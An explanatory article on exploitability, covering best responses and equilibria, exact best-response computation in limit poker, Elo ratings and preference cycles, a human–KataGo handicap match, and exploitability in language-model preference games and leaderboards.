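# Measuring exploitability in poker, Go and language-model preference games

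## What exploitability is and how it is defined

Exploitability is a measure from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It is how much more a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it than a flawless strategy would lose. Poker researchers adopted it because a program can beat everyone it meets and still have a weakness that nobody has found. Go researchers have looked for such weaknesses by training opponents against one particular program. Since about 2023, several groups have trained language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to play a game in which two models answer the same question and the preferred answer wins. The same few definitions of exploitability apply in all three settings.

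### Best response and equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same moment; rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, one player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game. A strategy, called a policy in machine learning, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. "Always rock" is a policy, and so is "roll a die and choose accordingly". Game theorists call a policy that randomises in this way a mixed strategy.

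*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who plays rock 25% of the time, paper 60% and scissors 15%. Against this opponent, rock wins 15% of rounds and loses 60%, for an average score of −0.45 per round. Paper averages 0.10 and scissors 0.35. Always playing scissors is therefore the best response, the policy that scores highest against this fixed opponent. Randomising cannot improve on it, because a mixture's score is the weighted average of its actions' scores. In games like this, you can therefore find a best response by trying each action in turn.

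A policy is the rule a player uses to choose moves, not a count of the moves played so far. Someone who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each move a third of the time, but loses every round to an opponent who knows the order.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action at random with probability one third. Rock, paper and scissors all average zero against that policy, so no opponent can exploit it. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the most one player can secure on average equals the least to which the other player can hold them. This amount is the value of the game. An equilibrium policy is therefore guaranteed to average at least that much against any opponent.

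### The formula

The exploitability of a policy is the distance between the value of the game and what the policy earns in its worst case. In symbols, with v for the value, u for average winnings and b(π) for a best response to the policy π:

ε(π) = v − u(π, b(π))

The paper-heavy player above has an exploitability of 0 − (−0.35) = 0.35 per round. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and the equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0.

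In a large game, nobody knows v. It need not be zero for each player, because one seat can be better than the other. In two-player limit hold'em, the simplest form of poker that people play seriously, the dealer has the advantage. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts this advantage between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Calculating that range required very nearly solving the game.

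Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, get round the problem by letting the agent play both seats. Write π₁ and π₂ for its policies in the first and second seat, b₂ for the best response to π₁, and b₁ for the best response to π₂. The agent falls short of the value by v₁ − u₁(π₁, b₂) in the first seat and by v₂ − u₂(b₁, π₂) in the second. Add the two. The game is zero-sum, so v₁ and v₂ cancel, and each remaining term is just the best responder's winnings with the sign turned round. Averaged over the seats, this gives:

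ε(π) = [u₂(π₁, b₂) + u₁(b₁, π₂)] / 2

An invented example shows how the seat values cancel. The dealer's seat is worth 88 and the other seat −88. Against a best responder, an agent wins 60 as dealer and loses 120 in the other seat. The best responder's winnings are therefore −60 and 120, which average 30 without any need for the seat values. Subtracting the agent's results from the seat values gives the same answer, since the agent falls short by 28 as dealer and by 32 in the other seat, which also average 30.

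NashConv and the duality gap are two other common names for nearly the same quantity. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) define NashConv in *OpenSpiel*, a software library of games and learning algorithms, as the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the sum in square brackets above, so exploitability is NashConv divided by two. The duality gap, a term from optimisation, is the most that an attacker can win against a policy minus the least that the policy is sure to win. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) defines exploitability as half of this difference, which is again the bracketed sum.

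The lower bound on the dealer's advantage, 87.7, is what the program of Bowling and colleagues is sure to win as dealer. The upper bound, 89.7, is the most that any dealer can win against it. The difference, 2.0, is the program's duality gap, and half of that matches, up to rounding, the exploitability of 0.986 that Bowling and colleagues calculated.

Papers define exploitability differently. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), for example, uses the term for the sum before halving. A factor of two between papers may therefore reflect only a difference in definition. From here on, exploitability always means the halved sum.

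### The preference game

In a preference game, the players are two policies for writing text. Both receive the same prompt, each writes a response, and the preferred response wins. The judge can be a person or a preference model, which is trained to estimate the probability that people would choose one response over another. Each pair of responses y and y′ then has a probability P(y beats y′), and P(y beats y′) + P(y′ beats y) = 1, so a response beats an identical response with probability 1/2.

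The game is symmetric: swapping the players changes nothing. A policy that plays against a copy of itself wins half the time, and so neither player can be sure of more than half. The value is 1/2 and the two seats are the same, which makes the formula short:

ε(π) = (win rate of the best response against π) − 1/2

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, subtract 1/2 from every probability, which makes the game zero-sum with value zero. They show that the duality gap is then twice the exploitability, which is the margin of the single best answer. With many prompts, a best response picks the strongest answer to each prompt separately, and the exploitability is the average of these margins over prompts. This analysis leaves out the penalty that most training methods add for straying from the starting model.

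Preferences between responses are treated as a game because groups of people easily produce cyclic preferences, which the usual scoring approach rules out. That approach gives each response a score and lets the difference between two scores determine the probability of winning. The response with the highest score would then win at least half the time against every other, so always giving that response would be an equilibrium. But suppose a third of a population ranks three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every answer loses to another, but an equilibrium over mixtures of answers always exists. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, note that other fields call this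 equilibrium a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery.

A lopsided cycle makes a better example than an even one. Suppose that for some prompt there are only three possible answers, and that A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.8. (A crowd of individually consistent people could not quite produce these numbers. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements, so the three probabilities could not add up to more than 2, and here they add up to 2.1. A preference model can output them all the same.)

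The equilibrium can be calculated from the margins over one half, which are 0.2 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A. In a three-way cycle, the weight of each answer is proportional to the margin between the other two. A, B and C therefore have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, or probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Against this mixture, A wins with probability 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for B and C. In any symmetric zero-sum game, every action that the equilibrium plays with positive probability earns exactly the game's value against it. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses this property.

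| Policy | Best response | Its win rate | Exploitability | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Always B | A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Always C | B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A, B, C with probability 1/3 each | C | about 0.567 | about 0.067 | about 0.133 |
| A 1/6, B 1/2, C 1/3 | any answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium weights do not rank the answers by quality. B gets half the weight even though it wins only 47% of the time against an opponent who picks answers uniformly at random, the same as A and less than C's 57%. B gets this much weight because it is the only answer that beats C. With too little B, an opponent could exploit the mixture by always answering C.

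The payoff scale, like the factor of two, changes the exploitability value. Ma and colleagues define the payoff as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which ranges from −1 to 1. On their scale, a best response to "always A" gains 0.6 rather than 0.3.

### Hidden information, and the rules of poker and Go

Rock-paper-scissors can also be played in turns. The first player writes a choice on a slip of paper and lays it face down, then the second player does the same without knowing what the first player chose. Game theorists call the set of all situations that a player cannot tell apart an information set. A policy has to prescribe the same action probabilities in every situation in the set.

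Poker consists largely of such groups, because each player holds private cards. Kuhn poker, a toy version that Bowling and colleagues use as an illustration, has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the game allows at most one bet, of one more chip. Suppose the first player holds the queen and passes, and the second player bets. The first player cannot tell whether the second has the king or is bluffing with the jack. Folding loses one chip either way, while calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king.

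The best response depends on the second player's policy. Suppose that player bets every king and bluffs with a fraction q of jacks. Calling then earns 2(q − 1)/(q + 1) on average, while folding earns −1, so the best response is to call if q is more than one third and fold if it is less.

The best responder in this calculation knows the opponent's whole policy but not the opponent's card. A responder that could see the card would call against every jack and fold against every king, so its winnings would overstate the exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) exclude this when they train a program to find best responses. Their program calculates how likely each hidden hand is, given the opponent's policy and the play so far, and chooses its action on that basis.

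In heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em, the dealer starts the pot with a forced bet called the small blind, and the other player adds the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards then go face up on the table (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after the flop, the turn and the river. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the player with the stronger poker hand wins the pot. The players alternate as dealer from hand to hand.

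The two main versions differ in the betting. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and allow at most four bets a round, with the blinds counting as the first (Johanson, 2013, *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*). In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to all their remaining chips ("all-in"). In the research version, both players' chips reset to the same number before each hand, so every hand is a new copy of the same game.

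Poker researchers report results in milliblinds per game (mb/g), where a milliblind is one thousandth of a big blind and a "game" is a single hand. Some papers write the unit as mbb/g or mbb/h. A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other, an average of 750 mb/g. Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a strong professional should aim to win at least 50 mb/g.

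Go has no hidden information and no chance. Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, or alive, because the opponent cannot fill both at once, and a stone placed on either one would have no liberty. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

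Each side then scores its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones surround. White gets extra points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent ties. Human players agree at the end on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The rules that computer programs commonly use instead treat every stone still on the board as alive, so a player must capture doomed enemy stones to get credit for them.

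Limit hold'em, no-limit hold'em and Go differ in size as much as in their rules. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of decision points on the order of 10¹⁴ for limit hold'em, more than 10¹⁶⁰ for no-limit hold'em, and about 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. With effort and some clever methods, computers can work through every decision point in limit hold'em, but not in the other two games.

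### Why exploitability is not average winnings

Exploitability describes a rather severe worst case, in which a best-responding opponent knows the entire policy in advance and the policy never adapts. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent without such knowledge could win the full amount from the poker programs they measured. A policy's exploitability can also differ greatly from its average winnings against real opponents, which tournaments and ratings such as Elo summarise.

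The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors averages zero against "always rock", although a player who noticed the pattern could win every round by switching to paper. Similarly, the equilibrium mixture in the three-answer game beats "always A" exactly half the time, even though "always A" is the worst policy in the table and loses to C 80% of the time. The uniform policy is itself exploitable, but it does better against "always A", winning about 53% of the time.

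An equilibrium policy does profit from some mistakes. If we add a fourth answer, D, that loses to each of the others with probability 0.9, the equilibrium never plays D and wins 90% of the time against an opponent who always does. But it cannot profit from an opponent who uses only the actions that appear in the equilibrium, even if the opponent uses them in the wrong proportions.

In real poker, a nearly perfect strategy can win much less than a best response would. Cepheus, the nearly perfect limit hold'em program that Bowling and colleagues built, won 18.9 mb/g over two million hands against a 2009 program called Hyperborean. A best response would have won 441 mb/g, so Cepheus won about 4% of the possible amount.

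Targeting weak opponents can therefore win a player more, but it also makes the player easier to exploit. To beat "always rock", a player has to play paper more often, and an opponent can exploit that by playing scissors. PULPO, an entrant in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, gave up some safety in this way. Johanson and colleagues found it exploitable for 399 mb/g, the second-worst figure among the seven entrants they measured, but it won the event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field.

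In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) studied the trade-off with 43 programs, most of them from two old programming contests, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Uniform random play averaged 0.00 against the field, while the strongest program, Greenberg, averaged 288. Phasenbott averaged 232 a match but lost 112 to its worst opponent in the field, whereas Shofar averaged 152 and lost only 17. The researchers rank programs by average score minus worst loss, which puts Shofar slightly ahead of Phasenbott, but they acknowledge that other weights would suit other purposes. The worst losses are underestimates because they cover only opponents in the field. When the researchers trained new opponents against each program, the average worst loss rose from 316 to 420.

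In Go and chess, exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that has one hard-to-find losing line with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable, although the first would beat nearly everybody. They suggest also considering how hard the weakness is to find, for instance how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

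## What match results and ratings show

Developers of Go and chess programs rarely know how exploitable their programs are. They usually report an Elo rating, a single number calculated from match results, and many language-model leaderboards use similar ratings. A rating predicts how a player will do against opponents like those it has already played, provided that the results contain no rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

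### One number per player

Arpad Elo designed the system for chess. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted probability that i wins is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Under the Elo system, a player's expected score is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a common step size of 32, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher had an expected score of 0.24, so they gain 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and the opponent loses the same number.

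Statisticians call the same formula the Bradley-Terry model. Each player has a positive strength s, and i beats j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). Setting s = 10^(r/400), where r is the Elo rating, gives the Elo formula. Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly use this model, with responses as the players. They fit a reward R to each response so that y beats y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(R(y′) − R(y))). One unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

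With one number per player, the predictions cannot form a cycle. The formula also multiplies odds, so if A beats B three times for every loss and B does the same against C, it predicts that A will beat C nine times for every loss.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that Elo ratings can fail to predict results that form a cycle. If everyone plays everyone equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted total of wins matches the actual total. If three players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, each wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so all three win half their games and get the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every pairing, although the result is certain.

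Ratings mislead in a different way for the lopsided cycle among three answers from the previous section, in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 80%. A and B each win 45% of their comparisons with the other two answers, and C wins 60%. Elo therefore rates A and B equally and C about 70 points higher, which implies that C beats B 60% of the time, when it actually wins only 40%. B is the best response to "always C", even though it is tied for last in the ratings.

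### Splitting results into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues separate the part of a set of results that ratings can express from the part that they cannot. They first convert each win probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero for an even match and change sign when the players swap places. A player's rating is its average log-odds against the whole field, counting zero for itself. The difference between two players' ratings is the transitive part of their result, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. For the three answers, the split is:

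| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 60% | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 80% | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

In two of the three pairings, the transitive part alone predicts the wrong winner. Elo can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if the log-odds around every trio add up to zero, and here they add up to 2.64.

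To test this on real programs, Balduzzi and colleagues used published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and for an older program called Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one that used only a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one that used only a policy network, which proposes moves.

The researchers compared Elo with an extension, mElo, that gives each player two more numbers, a and b, and adds aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ to the predicted log-odds. This term can represent a cycle. For example, if three players have equal ratings and their (a, b) points are evenly spaced around a circle, each has the same advantage over the next.

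| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo over policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while mElo predicted the right one in all three. Some improvement is unsurprising, because mElo uses three numbers per player to fit only 28 pairings. But the cycle appears in the raw results and does not depend on either model. It shows that serious Go programs can form cycles, though a single trio is not enough to show how often they do.

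A game can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. Suppose X beats Y 51% of the time and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 99% of the time. The order X, Y, Z is consistent, since each player beats everyone below them. But Y collects far more wins, so Elo ranks Y first and predicts that Y beats X about 65% of the time. The log-odds around this trio add up to 4.4, more than the 2.64 for the cycle of three answers. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a consistent order even though the gaps between players do not add up as Elo requires. A poor Elo fit is therefore weak evidence of cycles. The direct test is to look for three players who beat one another in a circle.

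### Do cycles shrink as skill rises?

Most real games have both a transitive and a cyclic component, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023). If the cyclic component shrank among strong players, a high rating would be some evidence that a program has no easy counter. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose that it does shrink in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where players have many styles, and narrows again towards perfect play.

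"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves part of its claim, namely that very long cycles exist. In the proof, each of a large set of Go players has its own number. Each player signals its number in the opening by the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board, where the stones do no harm. Each then reads the other's number and looks up in a shared table which of them should win, and the designated loser resigns. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Half a Go board has room for at least 1,000 bits of signalling, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even noughts and crosses allows any pattern among 47 strategies.

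The researchers acknowledge that nobody would play like this. Such strategies belong in the wide middle of the spinning top, and the proof does not show that the top narrows above them. For evidence that it does, Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments with nine games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players from standard search programs by varying the search depth and random seed, and they included some players that tried to lose. For the video game StarCraft II, they used agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game.

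They then sorted the players into layers. The first layer contains every player with positive weight in an equilibrium mixture over the whole sample. They removed those players, found an equilibrium among the rest to form the second layer, and repeated this until no players were left. If players have a perfectly consistent ranking, each layer holds one player, whereas rock, paper and scissors all share a layer. In all nine games, the layers were largest at intermediate skill levels and smaller at low and high ones, but in 3×3 Go even the strongest layers contained several players.

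Some games that theorists invented for study did not fit the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, where two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, the layers kept growing as skill rose. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the spinning-top shape in chess, whether a layer's height is its average Elo rating or its win rate. Each "player" in that analysis was a band of Elo ratings, so the analysis would not detect cycles between individual styles within a band.

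These experiments provide little evidence about exploitability because their results depend on which players are in the sample. Suppose a champion beats the other 999 players and so forms the top layer alone. Now add a player that beats the champion and loses to everyone else. The champion is no longer an equilibrium by itself, and the new top layer contains the champion, the newcomer and at least one of the others. Because the newcomer loses even to the weakest player, adding it creates a cycle that runs from the top of the skill range to the bottom. No search program in the sample was looking for such a player, but researchers later did so by training adversaries against KataGo, a leading Go program.

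Czarnecki and colleagues warn that cycles may affect trained programs more than people. They cite the weaknesses that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and the "exploiter" agents that DeepMind trained to find flaws in AlphaStar.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He lost the first and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points on 21 July (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times).

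Shin took Black and began each game against KataGo with two stones already on the board, a head start worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News's report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), from the Go teaching site Go Magic, describes these terms as an attempt to give the two sides roughly equal chances, since people can no longer compete with the best programs on level terms. In earlier matches without a handicap, Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016 and Ke Jie lost to it 3–0 in 2017.

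Shin played to protect the head start. In the second game, Shin won by 4.5 points after choosing a long, known opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The Seoul Shinmun article *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) also credits the comeback to taking territory and avoiding fights.

The result suggests that, under these time limits, the gap between the best human and KataGo is near two stones. Three games are too few to estimate it much more precisely, because a player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of three about 22% of the time.

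The match is even less informative about exploitability. A two-stone handicap game starts from a different position, so Shin's wins put no lower bound on how much KataGo can lose in an even game. Shin also played sound Go rather than searching for positions that KataGo misjudges. Much weaker players have beaten versions of KataGo without a handicap by steering it into such positions.

### Leaderboards for language models

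Most language-model leaderboards compare models' answers using either human votes or a language-model judge. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators then fit Bradley-Terry ratings to the votes. Some leaderboards that use a language-model judge save money by comparing every model with one fixed baseline.

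A fixed baseline works well only if preferences are consistent. If the lopsided cycle held among three models instead of three answers, the organisers' choice of baseline would determine which model ranked first. With A as the baseline, C would rank first, because it beats A 80% of the time. With B as the baseline, A would rank first, and with C as the baseline, B would.

Comparing every pair avoids that problem, but the ratings still depend on who enters. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have the same average log-odds. Adding a second copy of C gives B another opponent that it beats and A another that it loses to. B's average then exceeds A's by the equivalent of about 400 Elo points, although A still beats B 99% of the time. A developer could shift other models' ratings this way by entering several near-identical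 versions of a model.

Their remedy, Nash averaging, finds an equilibrium mixture over the entrants and scores each one against that mixture. Copies of a model share a single entrant's weight, so in the example all four score zero. But the equilibrium covers only the models that entered, so the scores cannot show whether some other model would beat the mixture.

Votes or judgments can look intransitive by chance. If three models are equally good, each pairing is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible sets of winners form a cycle. Leaving aside exact ties, a quarter of such trios will therefore look cyclic even though no model is really preferred. Collecting more votes per pairing does not lower this share if the models are equal, so a count of cycles means little unless the margins are larger than sampling error.

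Presentation order can also produce cycles. A judge that always picked the first answer shown would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the pairs appeared in those orders. Showing every pair in both orders would turn all three results into ties.

Models can be exploitable even when their leaderboard has no cycles. For example, three models, Red, Green and Blue, might be compared on only two prompts. On the first prompt, Red's answer beats Green's, Green's beats Blue's and Blue's beats Red's, each 70% of the time. On the second prompt, all three results are reversed. Every pairing then averages exactly 50% over the two prompts, so equal ratings fit the leaderboard perfectly. But a fourth model that gave Blue's answer to the first prompt and Green's to the second would beat Red 70% of the time. Red's exploitability is therefore at least 0.2, and so is that of Green and Blue, since each can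 be beaten by combining the other two models' answers in the same way.

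## Exact best responses in limit poker

In two-player limit hold'em, researchers can calculate exactly how much a program would lose to a best response, even if no such opponent has ever entered a competition. Ratings and match results can't show this loss. Johanson and colleagues made the calculation practical in 2011 and used it to measure more than three dozen strategies, including several that had competed against one another the year before.

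### The plain calculation

The calculation works backwards from the ends of the game. In the Kuhn poker hand from the first section, the first player holds the queen, passes and faces a bet. The opponent is equally likely to have the king or the jack. Suppose the opponent bets every king and half its jacks. The first player then faces a bet from a king with probability 1/2 and from a jack with probability 1/4. Poker researchers call these reach probabilities. Calling loses two chips to a king and wins two from a jack, for a weighted total of −2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = −0.5. Folding loses one chip in either case, for a total of −1 × (1/2 + 1/4) = −0.75. The best responder therefore calls, and the calculation uses −0.5 at the previous decision.

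The best-response calculation works backward from the end of the game. At each of the responder's decisions, it keeps the value of the best action. At the opponent's decisions and at the deals, it adds up the values of the branches, which are already weighted by their reach probabilities. The value at the start of the game is the best response's expected winnings. The exploitability is the average of this value over both seats.

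An exact best response can be computed in one pass through the game, but limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. (A state specifies both players' cards, so there are far more states than the roughly 10¹⁴ decision points that a player can tell apart.) At three billion states a second, that pass would take about ten years.

### Four ways to speed it up

The largest saving in computation comes from handling all the private hands together. A player can hold 1,326 pairs of cards. The plain method looks up the opponent's strategy again for each pair the responder might hold, even though the opponent cannot see those cards and so plays the same way whichever pair the responder holds.

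Johanson and colleagues instead walk through the public tree, which contains only the bets and the face-up cards. At each point, their program carries forward a list of reach probabilities, one for each hand the opponent might hold. On the way back, it returns a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. At the responder's decisions, it picks the best action for each hand separately, so the responder never acts on the opponent's hidden cards. The arithmetic is unchanged, but one strategy lookup replaces up to 1,326. Lookups are slow because a strategy can fill many gigabytes of disk, and the researchers estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

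The next speedup comes at the showdown, when the players compare hands. With five public cards on the table, 47 cards remain, so each player has 1,081 possible hands. Comparing each of one player's hands with each of the other's takes more than a million steps. But the result depends only on which hand ranks higher, so the program sorts the hands from weakest to strongest and goes through the list once, keeping running totals of the opponent's reach probability on weaker, equal and stronger hands.

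Because two players cannot hold the same card, the program must also subtract every opposing hand that contains either of the responder's two cards. This subtracts the hand made up of both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The program gets exactly the same answer as before, 7.7 times faster.

The program can shrink the public tree further because no suit outranks another in poker. A two of hearts and a two of spades are interchangeable until later cards make one of them more useful. There are 22,100 possible flops, but only 1,755 differ in more than the names of the suits. The program evaluates one flop of each kind and multiplies the result by the number of flops it represents. Across the whole game, this makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The shortcut is valid only if the strategy being tested also treats equivalent cards alike.

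Finally, the program divides the work among many processors. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and there are 1,755 flops that differ by more than a relabeling of suits. This gives 12,285 subgames for each seat, or 24,570 in all. Each can be solved independently in about 4.5 minutes, which adds up to 76 days on one processor. With 72 processors, the researchers could finish in just over a day.

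The results are exact, apart from tiny rounding errors. Johanson and colleagues found that a player who always raises is exploitable for 3,698 mb/g, which matches a figure a poker forum member worked out independently in 2007. A player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mb/g, more than the 750 mb/g for a player who always folds.

The best-response calculation needs a program's complete strategy, so the researchers had to ask rival developers to help measure their programs. The calculation does not directly apply to a program that adapts to its opponent during a match.

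### The 2010 competition

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, had two main events for limit hold'em. One repeatedly eliminated the weakest program until one remained, and the other rewarded total winnings against the whole field. The University of Alberta entered a version of its program Hyperborean in each. The table combines the exploitability figures with match results, some of which come from Johanson's *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016). All figures are in mb/g, and the ± values are 95% margins of error.

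| Program | Against Rockhopper | Against Hyperborean (elimination) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (elimination) | −3 ± 2 | – | 135 |
| Hyperborean (total winnings) | −1 ± 4 | 3 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 3 ± 6 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 3 ± 4 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | −31 ± 5 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | −2 ± 4 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | −70 ± 5 | 422 |

The top four programs finished within 7 mb/g of one another in these matches, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 300 mb/g. Rockhopper, which ranked first, was the most exploitable of the four. PULPO, which was also highly exploitable, won the event for total winnings and nearly tied with the least exploitable program in the table.

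A match result puts a lower bound on exploitability. Rockhopper's win over Littlerock shows that Littlerock is exploitable for at least about 77 mb/g, but the true figure is over five times as high. The matches in the table give no useful bound for Rockhopper because none of these opponents beat it.

The two measures can also agree. In 2012, the program Slumbot won both events and, at 91 mb/g, was the least exploitable of the four entrants that Johanson measured.

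### Counterfactual regret minimisation

All the programs in the 2010 table except PULPO tried to approximate an equilibrium. Most competitors came to use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that dates from 2007. In CFR, two copies of a program play each other over many rounds. After each round, the program calculates how much more each action at each decision would have earned than the current strategy did. This difference is the action's regret.

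In the Kuhn poker example, calling with the queen was worth −0.5 and folding −0.75. If the first player currently calls half the time, the average is −0.625, so calling has a regret of 0.125 and folding −0.125. The program adds each regret to that action's running total for this decision. In the next round, it chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. If these were the only entries so far, it would call every time.

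The second player adjusts too. Against someone who always calls, a bluff with the jack loses two chips, while passing loses only one. Bluffing therefore builds up negative regret and becomes rarer, until calling with the queen no longer does better than folding and the first player starts to fold again. The two strategies may keep changing in response to each other, but their averages over all rounds converge. The average bluffing rate approaches one third, the break-even point from the first section.

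The weights are called "counterfactual" because they leave out how often the first player's own strategy would have led to this decision. The reach probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 include only the opponent's choices and the luck of the deal, so the program can learn what to do in situations it currently avoids.

Low regret leads to low exploitability. A player's average regret over a run is what the best single strategy would have earned per round against the opponent's average strategy, minus what the player actually earned per round. Adding the two players' average regrets cancels their actual earnings, because one player's winnings are the other's losses, and leaves the sum of the two best-response values. This sum is the duality gap of the average strategies, which is twice their exploitability. CFR guarantees an upper bound on average regret that shrinks in proportion to one over the square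 root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the bound.

### Solving a smaller game

In 2010, the full game of limit hold'em was still too large to solve with CFR. Competitors instead solved an abstraction, a smaller version of the game, and used its solution in the real one. A typical abstraction sorts hands into buckets by how likely they are to win and to improve, and the program has to play every hand in a bucket the same way. As computers improved, teams used more buckets, assuming that a more detailed abstraction would give a less exploitable strategy.

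In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed that this assumption can fail. They used Leduc hold'em, a toy game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and one public card appears between two rounds of betting. A private card that matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher private card wins. They solved the game many times with different abstractions for the two players and measured how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the full game, in thousandths of a two-chip bet.

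| First player's view of the cards | Second player's view of the cards | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Jack and queen merged | Jack and queen merged | 272 |
| All three ranks distinct | All three ranks distinct | 360 |
| Full game | All three ranks distinct | 491 |
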